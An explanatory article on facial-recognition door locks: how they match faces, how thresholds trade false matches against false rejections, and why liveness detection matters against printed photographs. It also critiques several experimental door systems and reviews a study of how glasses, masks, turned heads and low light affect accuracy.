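# Facial recognition for door access control: failures in darkness, with turned heads and against printed photographs

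## How a face-reading door decides whom to admit

Facial recognition door access control uses a camera in place of a key, card or code. The lock stores a numerical description, called a template, of each permitted person's face. Recording a face to create a template is called enrolment. The door unlocks when the face in front of the camera is similar enough to one of the templates. Manufacturers sell these locks for homes, and offices use the same technique at staff entrances.

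Research on recognising faces by computer goes back to the 1960s, when Woody Bledsoe, Helen Chan Wolf and Charles Bisson had an operator mark points such as the pupils and the corners of the eyes on a photograph. A computer then calculated 20 distances from these points and compared them with the distances for other photographs. Current systems locate the points automatically and describe the face with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training examples instead of hand-written rules.

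A face-recognition lock can keep out an authorized person, for instance because the porch is dark, the person's head is turned or a scarf covers their mouth. It can also let in an unauthorized person, most easily when they show the camera a printed photograph of someone who is authorized. Each failure occurs at a particular step between when the person approaches the door and when the bolt moves.

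### From the approach to the bolt

A battery-powered lock cannot keep its camera on all day. While a face-lock development kit from the Dutch chipmaker NXP waits for someone to approach, it powers only a passive infrared sensor, which responds to the heat of a moving body, and a small controller in its deepest sleep state. According to NXP's *SLN-VIZNLC-IOT Power Consumption Features* (2023), the kit then draws about 1.1 milliwatts. When somebody approaches, the sensor wakes the controller, which switches on the main processor, the cameras and the screen, and consumption rises to about 1.5 watts, nearly 1,400 times as much. According to DigiKey's *Quickly Implement Spoofing-Resistant Face Recognition Without a Cloud Connection*, the same processor can wake and complete a recognition in less than 800 milliseconds.

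The software first looks for a face in the picture. A neural network called a detector returns a box around each face and the positions of five landmarks: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth. If several people are in view, the system needs a rule for choosing among them. Palmetshofer, Findling and Kurz (2026), in *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms*, take the largest face, assuming it belongs to the person using the device. If the detector finds no face, the attempt ends without a comparison.

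The software then aligns the face by rotating, scaling and shifting the picture until the five landmarks fall on fixed positions in a small standard image. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a crowd-monitoring system, uses an image of 112 by 112 pixels. Alignment removes differences in distance and sideways tilt, but it cannot recover the half of a face that a turned head hides from the camera.

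A second network converts the aligned image into an embedding, a list of numbers, usually 512 of them. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critical study of the technology, describes how about 2 million pixel values in the original scene shrink to 12,544 pixels after alignment, then to 512 numbers, then to a single similarity score. None of the 512 numbers need correspond to a feature a person would name, such as the width of the nose. Developers train the network on many labelled photographs so that embeddings of the same person lie close together and those of different people lie far apart. The people who enrol at a door need not appear in those photographs. *City Sentinel* (2026), which describes a surveillance system, puts a 512-number embedding at about 2 kilobytes, so 500 of them, stored as templates, fit into roughly a megabyte.

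To compare the new embedding x with a template y, most systems compute their cosine similarity:

s = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the products. The denominator divides out the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in 512-dimensional space. The result is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which ranges from −1 to 1, with higher values meaning a closer resemblance. A score of 0.5, for example, corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

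Many systems store several templates for each person and must combine the resulting scores into one. The side-view recognition system in *Let the Gallery Learn Itself* (2026) uses the highest score among a person's templates, so one good match is enough. Palmetshofer and colleagues instead take a fixed percentile of the scores, which makes the result depend less on any single enrolment image.

Finally, the software compares the score with a threshold. If the score is at or above the threshold, the system treats the face as a match and signals the lock to open; otherwise, the door stays locked. In one NXP hardware design, a separate controller at the rear of the lock operates the motor.

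### Where to set the threshold

No threshold admits every authorized person and rejects everyone else, because two images of the same person sometimes resemble each other less than images of two different people do. Two rates measure the resulting errors. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as matches. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

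Suppose a tester makes ten comparisons in which both faces belong to the same person and ten in which they belong to different people. The invented scores for the same person are 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55, 0.47, 0.38 and 0.29. For different people they are 0.44, 0.33, 0.26, 0.21, 0.15, 0.11, 0.06, 0.02, −0.03 and −0.08.

| Threshold | Same-person scores below it | FNMR | Different-person scores at or above it | FMR |
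|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | 0% | 0.44, 0.33, 0.26 | 30% |
| 0.35 | 0.29 | 10% | 0.44 | 10% |
| 0.45 | 0.38, 0.29 | 20% | none | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.38, 0.29 | 40% | none | 0% |

Moving the threshold changes neither the faces nor the scores, only which error the scores produce. At 0.25 every enrolled person enters, along with three strangers in ten. At 0.60 no stranger enters, but enrolled people fail four times in ten. (Ten comparisons are of course far too few to establish that an FMR is really zero.)

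The two error rates are equal, at 10%, when the threshold is 0.35. Researchers often quote this shared value, the equal error rate, to sum up a system's accuracy in one number. Some also set the threshold where the error rates are equal, which is at 0.5 for the system in *Let the Gallery Learn Itself*. That is a poor choice for a door, because a stranger who is wrongly accepted gets inside, while an enrolled person who is wrongly rejected can try again or type a code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies similar reasoning to online logins. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better, but only recommend an FNMR below 5%. These rules do not govern doors, but they provide a usable benchmark.

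A threshold means little outside the system it was chosen for. *City Sentinel*, *Let the Gallery Learn Itself* and *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* all use ArcFace, a widely used embedding method, but their thresholds are 0.35, 0.5 and 0.72. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* matched 81% of same-person pairs in a test under crowd conditions, an FNMR of 19%. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), a study of software that alters photographs to defeat recognition, calibrated a new threshold for every combination of network and image preparation. Scores between different people had a standard deviation of only about 0.11 on four standard networks, so moving the threshold by 0.1 can change the FMR a great deal. A lock maker who replaces the network, or even just the alignment step, has to calibrate again.

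### One claimed identity, or everyone enrolled

Face-reading doors use either verification or identification. In verification, a visitor presents a card or types a personal code, and the software compares the face with that one person's template. In identification, the software has only the face and must search all its templates for a match. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes verification as applying a threshold to the score of a single pair, and identification as ranking the whole database by similarity. A door that uses identification must still apply a threshold to the best candidate, or it would open for anyone.

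The distinction matters because a stranger at a searching door gets one chance of a false match for every template in it. Daugman, a computer scientist at Cambridge, derives the consequence in a few lines. A single comparison correctly fails to match the stranger with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them do so with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The chance that at least one template matches is the remainder:

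1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and 500 templates, the formula gives 1 − 0.99999^500, or about 0.5%, so the door would open for a stranger on about one attempt in 200. When the result is this small, multiplying 500 by 0.00001 gives nearly the same answer. At NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000, the chance with 500 templates is about 4.9%. Daugman's *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification* gives figures for a weaker matcher with an FMR of 1 in 1,000, for which the chance is 18% with 200 templates and 86% with 2,000. An FMR that sounds strict for a family's front door can therefore be too lax for an office, which has more templates.

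The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, which is a strong assumption. If the 500 templates belong to 100 people with five each, a stranger who does not resemble one of a person's templates probably does not resemble the other four either, so the true chance of a false match is lower than the formula gives. Multiplying the number of templates by the FMR still gives an upper limit if the FMR is right for that stranger, but often it is not. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* replaces the single FMR with a separate rate for each pairing of age group, sex and country of birth, so that a stranger's chance depends on who has enrolled. A sister of an enrolled person is more likely to be falsely matched than the average suggests. NIST also notes that a significant minority of search algorithms do not run N separate comparisons, and that some of them hold the false positive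 rate steady as the database grows. The formula does not apply to those algorithms, and only a trial with a full database will show how they behave.

The 0.5% is a rate per attempt, while the FMR is a rate per comparison. Product sheets and older studies tend to give a false acceptance rate (FAR) and a false rejection rate (FRR), which describe the outcome of a whole attempt and may include several comparisons or retries. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports that the access control and biometrics fields still use conflicting terms.

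### When the face is a photograph

All the figures so far concern zero-effort impostors, people who present their own faces without trying to resemble anyone else. NIST's rules allow a face only in combination with a physical item the person carries, partly because the FMR does not account for active impersonation and a picture of someone's face is easy to obtain. For access control, Busch (2024), in *Presentation Attack Detection*, similarly distinguishes one-to-one checks, where the face is one of two factors, from searches of everyone enrolled, where it is the only factor.

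The international standard for testing presentation attacks defines one as a presentation to the sensor with the goal of interfering with the operation of the system. The simplest example is holding up a printed photograph of an enrolled person. The defence is liveness detection, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera. Standards use the wider term presentation attack detection, which is reasonable because a live person can also attack the system by wearing makeup to look like somebody else. Busch notes that liveness detection does not suffice against makeup.

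Liveness detection also makes two kinds of error. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of a given type that it classifies as live people. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live people that it classifies as attacks. Making the check stricter lowers the APCER but generally raises the BPCER, just as a higher matching threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Busch advises against averaging the two rates and suggests reporting the BPCER at a stated APCER, such as 5%.

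APCER is calculated separately for each type of attack because an overall rate can hide a type that the system never detects. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) illustrates this with two imaginary systems that face ten types of attack in equal numbers. One detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, for a total of 90%. The other detects 85% of every type. The first system is the worse choice despite its higher total, because an attacker who discovers the tenth type can get past its detector every time. The standard also warns that error rates from one set of artefacts do not carry over to another set, and that a more skilled tester may obtain a higher rate with the same type. An APCER measured with one laboratory's printed photographs is therefore weak evidence of how well a system detects other people's prints, and no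 evidence of how well it detects masks.

A photograph opens the door only if it passes liveness detection and matches a template. Suppose attackers present printed photographs of enrolled people 1,000 times. If liveness detection has an APCER of 5% for such prints, it stops 950 and passes 50. If 90% of those 50 match a template, 45 open the door, a success rate of 4.5%. ISO/IEC call this rate for the whole system the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), and NIST recommends keeping it below 7%. The 90% match rate must be measured on prints that passed liveness detection, because a sharp, well-lit print may do better than a poor one at both stages.

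Without liveness detection, and with the same match rate, the 1,000 photographs would open the door 900 times. A thousand live strangers, each compared with one template at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, would open it an expected 0.01 times. The matcher is equally accurate in both cases. The photographs are accepted because the matcher measures resemblance, and a good photograph resembles its subject.

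Liveness detection also rejects some enrolled people. If the BPCER is 2% and the FNMR is 3%, liveness detection turns away 20 of 1,000 legitimate entrants and matching turns away about 29 of the other 980. Nearly 5% fail at the first attempt, about two fifths of them at the liveness check.

How well a lock can tell a live face from a flat one depends largely on its sensor. The main types are these:

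- A colour camera records visible light and needs a lamp or daylight to work.
- A near-infrared camera records light just beyond visible red, which the lock can emit in the dark without dazzling anyone.
- A colour and infrared pair supplies two different pictures of one face, which NXP uses for liveness detection without a 3D camera.
- A structured-light camera projects a pattern onto the face and calculates depth from the way the pattern bends; NXP sells a lock kit of this type as well.
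- A time-of-flight camera calculates depth from the time that light takes to reach the face and return.

Some designs use two kinds of image. A lock that the chipmaker onsemi (2025) developed with partners uses a flat image to identify the person and a depth image to confirm that a real person is standing there.

### Why poor images and photographs fail in opposite directions

Darkness, a turned head or sunglasses make an image less like the person's stored template. This lowers the match score, and if the score falls below the threshold, the door stays shut. Sometimes the detector finds no face, so the software computes no score. iTeh's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* lists this failure to acquire separately from the false non-match rate (FNMR), which can mislead a buyer. A lock may have an excellent FNMR on the faces it finds and still shut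 out enrolled people because it finds too few. A poor image seldom makes a stranger look like a particular enrolled person, so bad conditions mostly keep out people the door should admit. However, heavy blur or a very small face can increase false matches when the software searches a large database.

A printed photograph can avoid the problems of poor light and turned heads, because whoever prints it can choose a frontal, evenly lit picture. ISO/IEC note that samples from artefacts can be of better quality than samples from live people. Tests of recognition in poor light therefore don't show how a lock will respond to a print, and a lock that resists prints may still recognise people very poorly in the dark.

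These failures need different remedies. Enrolling people from several angles raises their scores when they turn their heads, but it does not stop photographs, and every extra template gives a stranger another chance to match. Liveness detection stops photographs, but it cannot admit anyone whom the matcher has rejected. Lowering the threshold to help people in the dark raises the false match rate for everybody, even in daylight. Liveness detection also relies on the camera's images, so in dim light it may reject live people or accept photographs.

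## Two experimental doors and what their tests could show

Two students at Halmstad University in Sweden built an office entrance with facial recognition for a company as their bachelor's thesis. Tkauc, Tran and colleagues (2020) report in *Cloud-Based Face and Speech Recognition for Access Control Applications* that the system told employees and impostors apart in all 400 trials. The result is good for a student project but supports a much weaker conclusion than it seems to.

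### An office entrance with a face and a code

A touchscreen, a camera and a Raspberry Pi (a very small computer) sat outside the door. A second Raspberry Pi inside the office controlled the lock. An employee pressed a button and stood in front of the camera. The system then sent a picture to Rekognition, Amazon's cloud service for analysing images, which compared it with the company's staff pictures and returned a similarity score as a percentage.

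When a score exceeded the threshold, the system sent a random four-digit code to the matched employee on Slack, the company's messaging service. The employee had to type the code on the touchscreen to open the door. After three wrong entries, the employee had to start again from the photograph.

The students added the code as a safeguard against photographs, since Rekognition had no liveness detection at the time. A stranger who held up an employee's picture might pass the face match, but the code would go to the employee, and a stranger guessing it would have a 3 in 10,000 chance per round. Against a photograph, the face match therefore does little more than choose who receives the code. The code accounted for 27% of the 20.3 seconds the door took to open on average, the picture for 22% and the comparison in the cloud for 51%. Staff also needed Slack within reach to receive the code, although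 the company had wanted to spare them from carrying tags.

Twenty employees made ten genuine attempts each, and the team simulated five impostor attempts against each of the 40 employees in the database, giving 200 trials of each kind. The paper does not say who played the impostors. The lowest genuine score was 94.25% and the highest impostor score was 73.1%, so any threshold between the two would have accepted every genuine attempt and rejected every impostor attempt.

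### What 200 trials without an error can prove

A door with a real error rate can easily get through 200 trials without a mistake. If the error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of an error-free run is (1 − p)^200. For an error rate of 1%, that comes to about 13%, so roughly one such door in seven or eight would pass with a perfect record. The usual convention is to look for the rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

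(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

The upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is 1.5%, so the trials are good evidence against rates above that but poor evidence against lower ones. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a 2002 guide, gives a shortcut called the Rule of 3, which puts the limit at about 3/N after N independent trials with no errors.

The 200 genuine trials were not independent, however, because each employee made ten of them. If the software recognises someone once, it will probably recognise the same face nine more times in the same light. In the extreme case, where each employee either always succeeds or always fails, the test contains only 20 separate results and the limit rises to about 14%. The appropriate figure lies between 1.5% and 14%, and finding it requires knowing how much the employees differed. This is why the guide puts the number of people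 ahead of the number of attempts.

Certification rules use the cautious end of that range. *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets out how the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for passwordless login, tests face and fingerprint readers. If a test produces no false rejections, 25 people count as only 25 genuine comparisons, even though each may make ten attempts. At FIDO's 80% confidence level, the Rule of 3 becomes a rule of 1.61, so the upper bound on the false rejection rate is 1.61/25, or 6.4%, just inside the limit of 7%. With the 20 employees in Halmstad, the bound would be 8%, so the system would have failed even with no false rejections.

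The impostor trials may also represent too few strangers. In use, the door compares each stranger with the pictures of all 40 employees. If each impostor trial was a comparison with only one employee, 200 trials are equivalent to five strangers trying the door once each. With no entries by five strangers, the upper 95% limit on the chance of admitting the next one is 45%. The true chance is surely far lower, because the highest impostor score was 21 points below the lowest genuine one. But rare errors tend to involve unusual cases, such as an employee's brother, and a small test may include none of them.

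The team could have made many more impostor comparisons without recruiting anybody. Comparing each of the 200 genuine pictures with the other 39 employees would have given 7,800 comparisons. These would not have been independent either, but they would have covered many more pairs of faces. The FIDO Alliance has its laboratories store every attempt so that they can make such comparisons. To protect privacy, the Halmstad system deleted each picture after use unless it scored above 99.5%. It added the high-scoring pictures to the employee's stored pictures and kept the ten most recent. If this updating ran during the trials, the software may have compared someone's tenth attempt with a picture taken a minute earlier, which would have raised the genuine scores. FIDO's testers switch such updating off once the system has adapted to its users.

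### Conditions the office test left out

The entrance was in a well-lit stairwell with no window nearby to throw sunlight on the camera. Tkauc and colleagues claim reliability only for that setting and the number of people they tested. They report no trials in darkness, with turned heads, with glasses or masks, or with photographs. The code should stop a photograph, but the paper does not report how often the face match alone would have accepted one.

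Yaghoubi, Randhawa and Ivkić (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, tested most of these conditions on another entry system built from a Raspberry Pi and Rekognition. The system recognised users in bright and dim light but failed in complete darkness. It had trouble recognising them when they turned their heads by 45 or 90 degrees. Sunglasses lowered the similarity score slightly but did not prevent recognition. The system also granted access when the team presented a high-quality photograph of a user.

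The article does not give the number of trials or the light level in lux for the dim-light test. These omissions hardly matter for the photograph test, because a single success proves that a photograph can get someone in. But a door that recognized people in a few dim-light trials could still shut out one enrolled person in ten every evening.

### A home entrance with local binary patterns

*Two-Factor Authentication Smart Entryway Using Modified LBPH Algorithm* (Ayop, Wan Mohamad Rosdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a home entrance built in Malaysia. It recognises faces with local binary pattern histograms (LBPH), a method simple enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, instead of sending pictures to a neural network in the cloud. A heat sensor detects a visitor and starts the recognition. If the software recognises the face, the visitor has 30 seconds to type a password. If it does not, the owner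 receives an alert on Telegram and can unlock the door remotely. Users memorise the password, so unlike the Halmstad code, it gives no protection against someone who has a photograph of the user and has watched them type.

LBPH describes a face by its texture. The software converts the picture to grey, so that each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and examines every pixel together with its eight neighbours. Take this invented patch:

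| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 92 | 120 | 60 |
| Middle | 80 | 100 | 130 |
| Bottom | 105 | 70 | 110 |

The middle pixel, 100, serves as the standard for the other eight. A neighbour that is at least as bright gets a 1 and a darker one gets a 0. Clockwise from the top left, the neighbours are 92, 120, 60, 130, 110, 70, 105 and 80, which gives 01011010. Read as a binary number, that is 90, and 90 becomes the code of the middle pixel. OpenCV, the free software library that the Malaysian team used, writes the rule as

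LBP = Σ 2^p · s(i_p − i_c), for p = 0 to 7

where i_c is the brightness of the middle pixel, i_p is the brightness of neighbour p, and s is 1 if the difference is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. The neighbours can have any order as long as it never changes.

Suppose a brighter lamp adds 40 to every pixel. The middle pixel becomes 140 and the top left one 132, but the difference between them is still −8. The other seven differences also stay the same, so the code remains 90. Multiplying every pixel by 1.5 changes the size of the differences but not their signs, so the code is again 90. Any change in brightness that keeps the pixels in the same order leaves the code unchanged.

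The edge of a shadow can change the order of the pixels' brightness. If it falls across the patch and lowers only the right-hand column by 50, the 130 drops to 80 and the 110 to 60. Both are now darker than the middle pixel, so the pattern becomes 01000010 and the code falls from 90 to 66. A shadow that covers the whole patch evenly leaves the code unchanged. A lamp to one side of a porch creates shadow edges beside the nose and under the brow.

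Rotating the patch moves the neighbours to new positions. A quarter turn clockwise changes 01011010 to 10010110, which is 150, although the skin is the same. When the head turns left or right, the camera also sees different skin, and the eyes and nose move to other parts of the picture.

Near darkness also causes errors, although the method tolerates changes in brightness. At a twentieth of the original light, the middle pixel drops from 100 to 5, and the top left one drops from 92 to 4.6, which the camera rounds to 5. This makes the two equal, so the first digit changes from 0 to 1 and the code rises from 90 to 218. Random noise in the camera also changes digits wherever neighbouring pixels differ by only a few levels, as most do in dim light.

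A full picture contains thousands of codes, which the software summarises in histograms. It usually divides the picture into a grid of 8 by 8 cells, as Margapuri, Penumajji and Neilsen (2021) explain in *PiBase*, which describes a home security system that uses the same method. In each cell, the software counts how often each of the 256 possible codes occurs. It then joins the 64 histograms end to end into a list of 16,384 numbers. The grid preserves the rough layout of the face, because a pattern typical of an eye counts only in the cell where it appears. The grid also makes turned heads harder to recognise, because an eye that has moved into the next cell no longer lines up with the stored one.

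### A confidence score that works backwards

To recognise a visitor, the software compares the new list with the list for each stored picture and finds the closest. The distance between two lists is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries, scaled by the size of the entries. Two identical pictures have a distance of 0, and the distance grows as the faces differ more. OpenCV calls this distance "confidence", although a higher value means a worse match, and treats a face as unknown if the value is above the threshold. The value can exceed 100, so it is not a percentage, and it is not the probability that the match is correct.

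Ayop and colleagues print these distances with percent signs and set the threshold at 70. They write in one paragraph that the system rejects faces below 70, and in the next that it rejects faces above 70. Only the second version fits OpenCV's definition and their own results, in which an unregistered person got values above 70.

The entrance has two models. The full-face model uses the whole face, and the partial-face model uses a box around the eyes and nose, or around the eyes alone if the nose is hidden. The team collected 150 images from each of four people, and three registered users appear in the results:

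| Registered user | Full-face model | Partial-face model | Partial-face model, with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without head covering | 51 | 48.38 | 52 |
| With head covering | 45 | 55.20 | 68 |
| Third user | 34 | 39.80 | 59 |

The text accompanying these figures concludes that the full-face model works best for the user with a head covering and the partial-face model for the user without one. When the numbers are read as distances, they support this conclusion, since 45 is a closer match than 55.20, and 48.38 is closer than 51. A later passage on facial expressions confirms that lower values are better. The paper is therefore wrong to state that the full-face model recognises users with head coverings "45% of the time", which could lead readers to take the numbers as confidence and think the table shows the reverse.

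The conclusion may not hold for other people, because it rests on one person with a head covering and one without. In further trials with normal, happy and sad expressions, the model that had done better for each of them did so again. For the third user, each model did better in two of the four comparisons. The distances also vary between tests. For the user without a head covering, the full-face model gave 51 in the first test and 59 with a normal expression in the second, a change three times as large as the gap between the two models in the first test.

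All three users passed while wearing masks because their distances stayed below the threshold of 70. The user with a head covering passed by only two points, wearing a mask that hid the nose and left little but the eyes visible. Raising the threshold would make the system less likely to reject such users, but it could also admit strangers, whose distances begin just above 70.

Overall accuracy was 80.83% for the full-face model and 70% for the partial-face model. Recall, the share of genuine attempts that the system accepted, was 87.77% and 83.26%, so registered users were refused about one time in eight with the full-face model and one in six with the partial-face model. Precision, the share of acceptances that were correct, was 91.48% and 80%. These figures are averages over users and cannot be used to calculate how often a stranger would get in. The full-face figures cannot come from a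 single count of trials, because the number of correctly rejected strangers would have to be negative. The paper does not give the underlying counts.

Recognition took 35 to 41 seconds with the full-face model and 13 to 15 seconds with the partial-face model, and the user still had to type the password afterwards. Even the partial-face model was much slower than NXP's lock kit, whose processor takes less than 0.8 seconds. Nevertheless, twenty people who filled in a questionnaire agreed strongly that the system would let them unlock the door more quickly. The camera recognised the user correctly at distances of 40 to 70 centimetres but not at 80 or 90.

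The team planned to test both models under different lighting and from different angles, and to try spoofing the partial-face model. The paper reports no separate results for any of these tests, although its conclusion states that low light and heavy disguises limit accuracy.

### A test plan for a door

A proper test would take each condition in which people will use the door and run three sets of trials in it: with enrolled people, with zero-effort impostors and with photographs of enrolled people. The three experimental doors fill only part of such a grid:

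| Condition | Enrolled people | Zero-effort impostors | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good light, facing the camera | None of 200 attempts refused (Tkauc and colleagues) | None of 200 attempts accepted (Tkauc and colleagues) | Accepted; lighting and number of trials not given (Yaghoubi and colleagues) |
| Dim light | Recognised; no count (Yaghoubi and colleagues) | No result | No result |
| Complete darkness | Not recognised; no count (Yaghoubi and colleagues) | No result | No result |
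| Head turned 45 or 90 degrees | Often not recognised; no count (Yaghoubi and colleagues) | No result | No result |
| Sunglasses | Recognised; no count (Yaghoubi and colleagues) | No result | No result |
| Mask | Three users recognised (Ayop and colleagues) | No result | No result |

Each column needs its own error rate, because an average could make a useless door look fairly good. In complete darkness, a door with only a colour camera refuses everybody, so it would get a perfect score for strangers and photographs and zero for the people it should admit.

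The FIDO Alliance also keeps the three rates separate. Its laboratories use one fixed threshold, so a manufacturer cannot use a lenient setting for enrolled people and a strict one for impostors. A device that switches to near infrared at night needs a separate test in that mode. The rules are a poor model for doors in one respect, because laboratories do not necessarily test surroundings that only increase false rejections, which FIDO regards as an inconvenience. For someone locked out in the dark, a false rejection may be more than an inconvenience, so a door test should include darkness whether or not the lock has a night mode.

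The number of people a test needs depends on what the manufacturer wants to claim. To show with 95% confidence that a door refuses fewer than 5% of enrolled people, the level NIST recommends for logins, the manufacturer must have about 60 of them try it, and the door must admit them all. To show with the same confidence that photographs succeed less than 7% of the time, it must test photographs of about 43 people, and the door must reject them all. The same 60 volunteers can go through every condition, preferably in random order so that practice does not favour whichever comes last.

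A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 is much harder to establish, because it takes 30,000 independent comparisons without an error. FIDO gets close to this number by comparing 245 people with one another, which produces 29,890 pairs. The software can make these comparisons from stored pictures, so a tester who saves the pictures from each condition can fill the whole impostor column without inviting any strangers. Someone has to hold each printed photograph up to the door, however, because liveness detection depends on what the sensor records at that moment. If the door also requires a code, the tester should note whether the photograph passed the face stage as well as whether the door opened, since the code can keep the door shut even after the camera has accepted the photograph.

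The Rule of 3 no longer applies once failures occur. For that case, *Biometric Testing Best Practices* gives a Rule of 30, under which a tester who has recorded 30 errors in independent trials can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. Recording 30 errors takes about 600 attempts at a rejection rate of 5%, but only 60 in a condition where half of all attempts fail. Conditions that cause frequent failures therefore take fewer attempts to measure, which makes their absence from published door tests harder to excuse.

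The guide also advises waiting one or two months between enrolment and testing, because people's hair changes. FIDO allows both in a single visit, which is convenient for the laboratory but overstates how well a door will work over years of use. ISO (2011) has a standard specifically for access control, with grades for performance. Under the British edition, BSI's *Information technology biometric performance testing and reporting*, a system earns a grade only if it meets that grade's performance level at 90% confidence.

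The final calculation has to allow for repeated attempts by the same person. FIDO does this by drawing volunteers at random from the original group, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and then drawing from each person's attempts in the same way. It repeats this at least 1,000 times and takes as its upper limit the error rate that 80% of the draws stay below. If one volunteer with thick glasses accounts for all the failures, some draws will leave that person out and others will include them three times. The error rates then vary widely and the upper limit rises, which is appropriate when the result depends so heavily on one person.

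## Glasses, masks, turned heads and low light compared in one experiment

Tests of the experimental doors don't establish whether sunglasses cause more refusals than a turned head, because the builders tested different people in different ways and seldom counted the failures. A fair comparison requires control over what each picture contains, which Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023) achieved in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* by using computer-generated people. They studied police use of facial recognition, in which software compares a poor picture of a suspect with photographs on file. But the two neural networks they tested, FaceNet and ArcFace, compute the kind of embeddings a lock uses, although FaceNet's contain 128 numbers instead of the usual 512.

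### Invented people in a six-person line-up

Commercial software from Synthesis AI produced 200,000 images of 8,000 invented people, with varying head positions, expressions, glasses, masks and lighting. Another advantage of invented people is that a matcher cannot have trained on pictures of them. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, measured how much such training can make a matcher look more accurate than it is. They took a standard set of test photographs and removed the people who probably also appeared in the matcher's training data. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the false non-match rate became 3.6 times as high.

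In each of the Berkeley trials, the matcher compared one picture, the probe, with six plain frontal portraits. One portrait showed the same person as the probe, and the other five showed the people whose embeddings were most similar to that person's. The trial counted as correct if the right portrait had the highest cosine similarity to the probe, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Only the probes included glasses, masks, turned heads or poor light.

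Accuracy here is the share of correct trials, and it depends heavily on the five decoys. When the team replaced them with people who looked less like the probe, FaceNet's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 94.9%. The team chose each network's decoys using that network's own embeddings, so FaceNet and ArcFace were tested on different line-ups.

Line-up accuracy differs from a door's error rates because a line-up has no threshold. Suppose a door has a threshold of 0.50, and an enrolled person in dark glasses scores 0.40 against their own portrait and at most 0.30 against the decoys. They are identified correctly in the line-up, but the door stays shut. If another person scores 0.70 against their own portrait and 0.72 against a decoy, the line-up result is an error. A door that checks a card first would still admit this person, and a door that searches all its templates would open under the wrong name.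 A loss of five points in the line-up therefore does not mean that five more people in a hundred would be locked out, but the experiment is better evidence of which conditions do the most harm.

### What each condition cost

| Probe picture | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.1% | 95.6% |
| Dark glasses, a mask or both | 68.2% | 91.4% |
| Head rotated more than 30 degrees | 70.5% | 93.8% |
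| Low light | 75.1% | 95.9% |
| All three | 63.1% | 88.4% |

Accessories did the most harm to both networks, rotation did less, and low light did almost no harm. However, the categories are broad. Glasses and masks share a row although they hide different halves of the face, and "rotated" covers turning, nodding and tilting the head.

FaceNet's baseline is probably a mistake. Norman and colleagues give 73.1% as its accuracy on real photographs and 75.5% as its accuracy on the invented faces, which are the ones in this test. They also describe the 75.1% in low light as steady, which fits 75.5% better. The choice of baseline changes the answer to whether the conditions make each other worse:

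| Loss in percentage points | Glasses or mask | Rotation | Low light | Sum of the three | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, from 73.1% | 4.9 | 2.6 | −2.0 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| FaceNet, from 75.5% | 7.3 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 12.7 | 12.4 |
| ArcFace, from 95.6% | 4.2 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 5.7 | 7.2 |

With a baseline of 73.1%, FaceNet's loss under the combination is nearly twice the sum of its single losses, which looks like a strong interaction, but the interaction disappears with a baseline of 75.5%.

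ArcFace lost 1.5 points more than the sum. The paper gives neither the number of line-ups in each condition nor a margin of error, so some of this may be chance. It also depends on the arithmetic. ArcFace's error rate was 4.4% at baseline, 8.6% with accessories, 6.2% with rotation and 4.1% in low light. If each condition multiplies the error rate by its own factor, the three together should produce

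4.4% × (8.6/4.4) × (6.2/4.4) × (4.1/4.4) ≈ 11.3%

The measured rate was 11.6%, so by this calculation ArcFace shows almost no interaction between conditions. The same calculation predicts 38.9% for FaceNet, which did slightly better at 36.9%. The team reports no results for pairs of conditions, so its figures cannot show whether, for example, sunglasses are especially harmful on a turned head.

### How small losses add up to many errors

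Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, tested sunglasses and blur much more closely. They used a phone app to add sunglasses to 15,088 real portraits, then searched for each person's latest portrait among everybody's older ones. They also blurred the portraits enough to reduce accuracy about as much as the sunglasses did. For each search they calculated a margin, which is the person's best score against their own older portraits minus their best score against anyone else's. A negative margin means the search returned the wrong person.

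With AdaFace, a matcher similar to ArcFace, sunglasses shifted the women's margins by 0.191, blur by 0.194, and both together by 0.370, slightly less than the sum. But the combination caused far more errors than the two did separately. The published percentages correspond to 3 wrong results among 575 women with sunglasses, 1 with blur and 26 with both.

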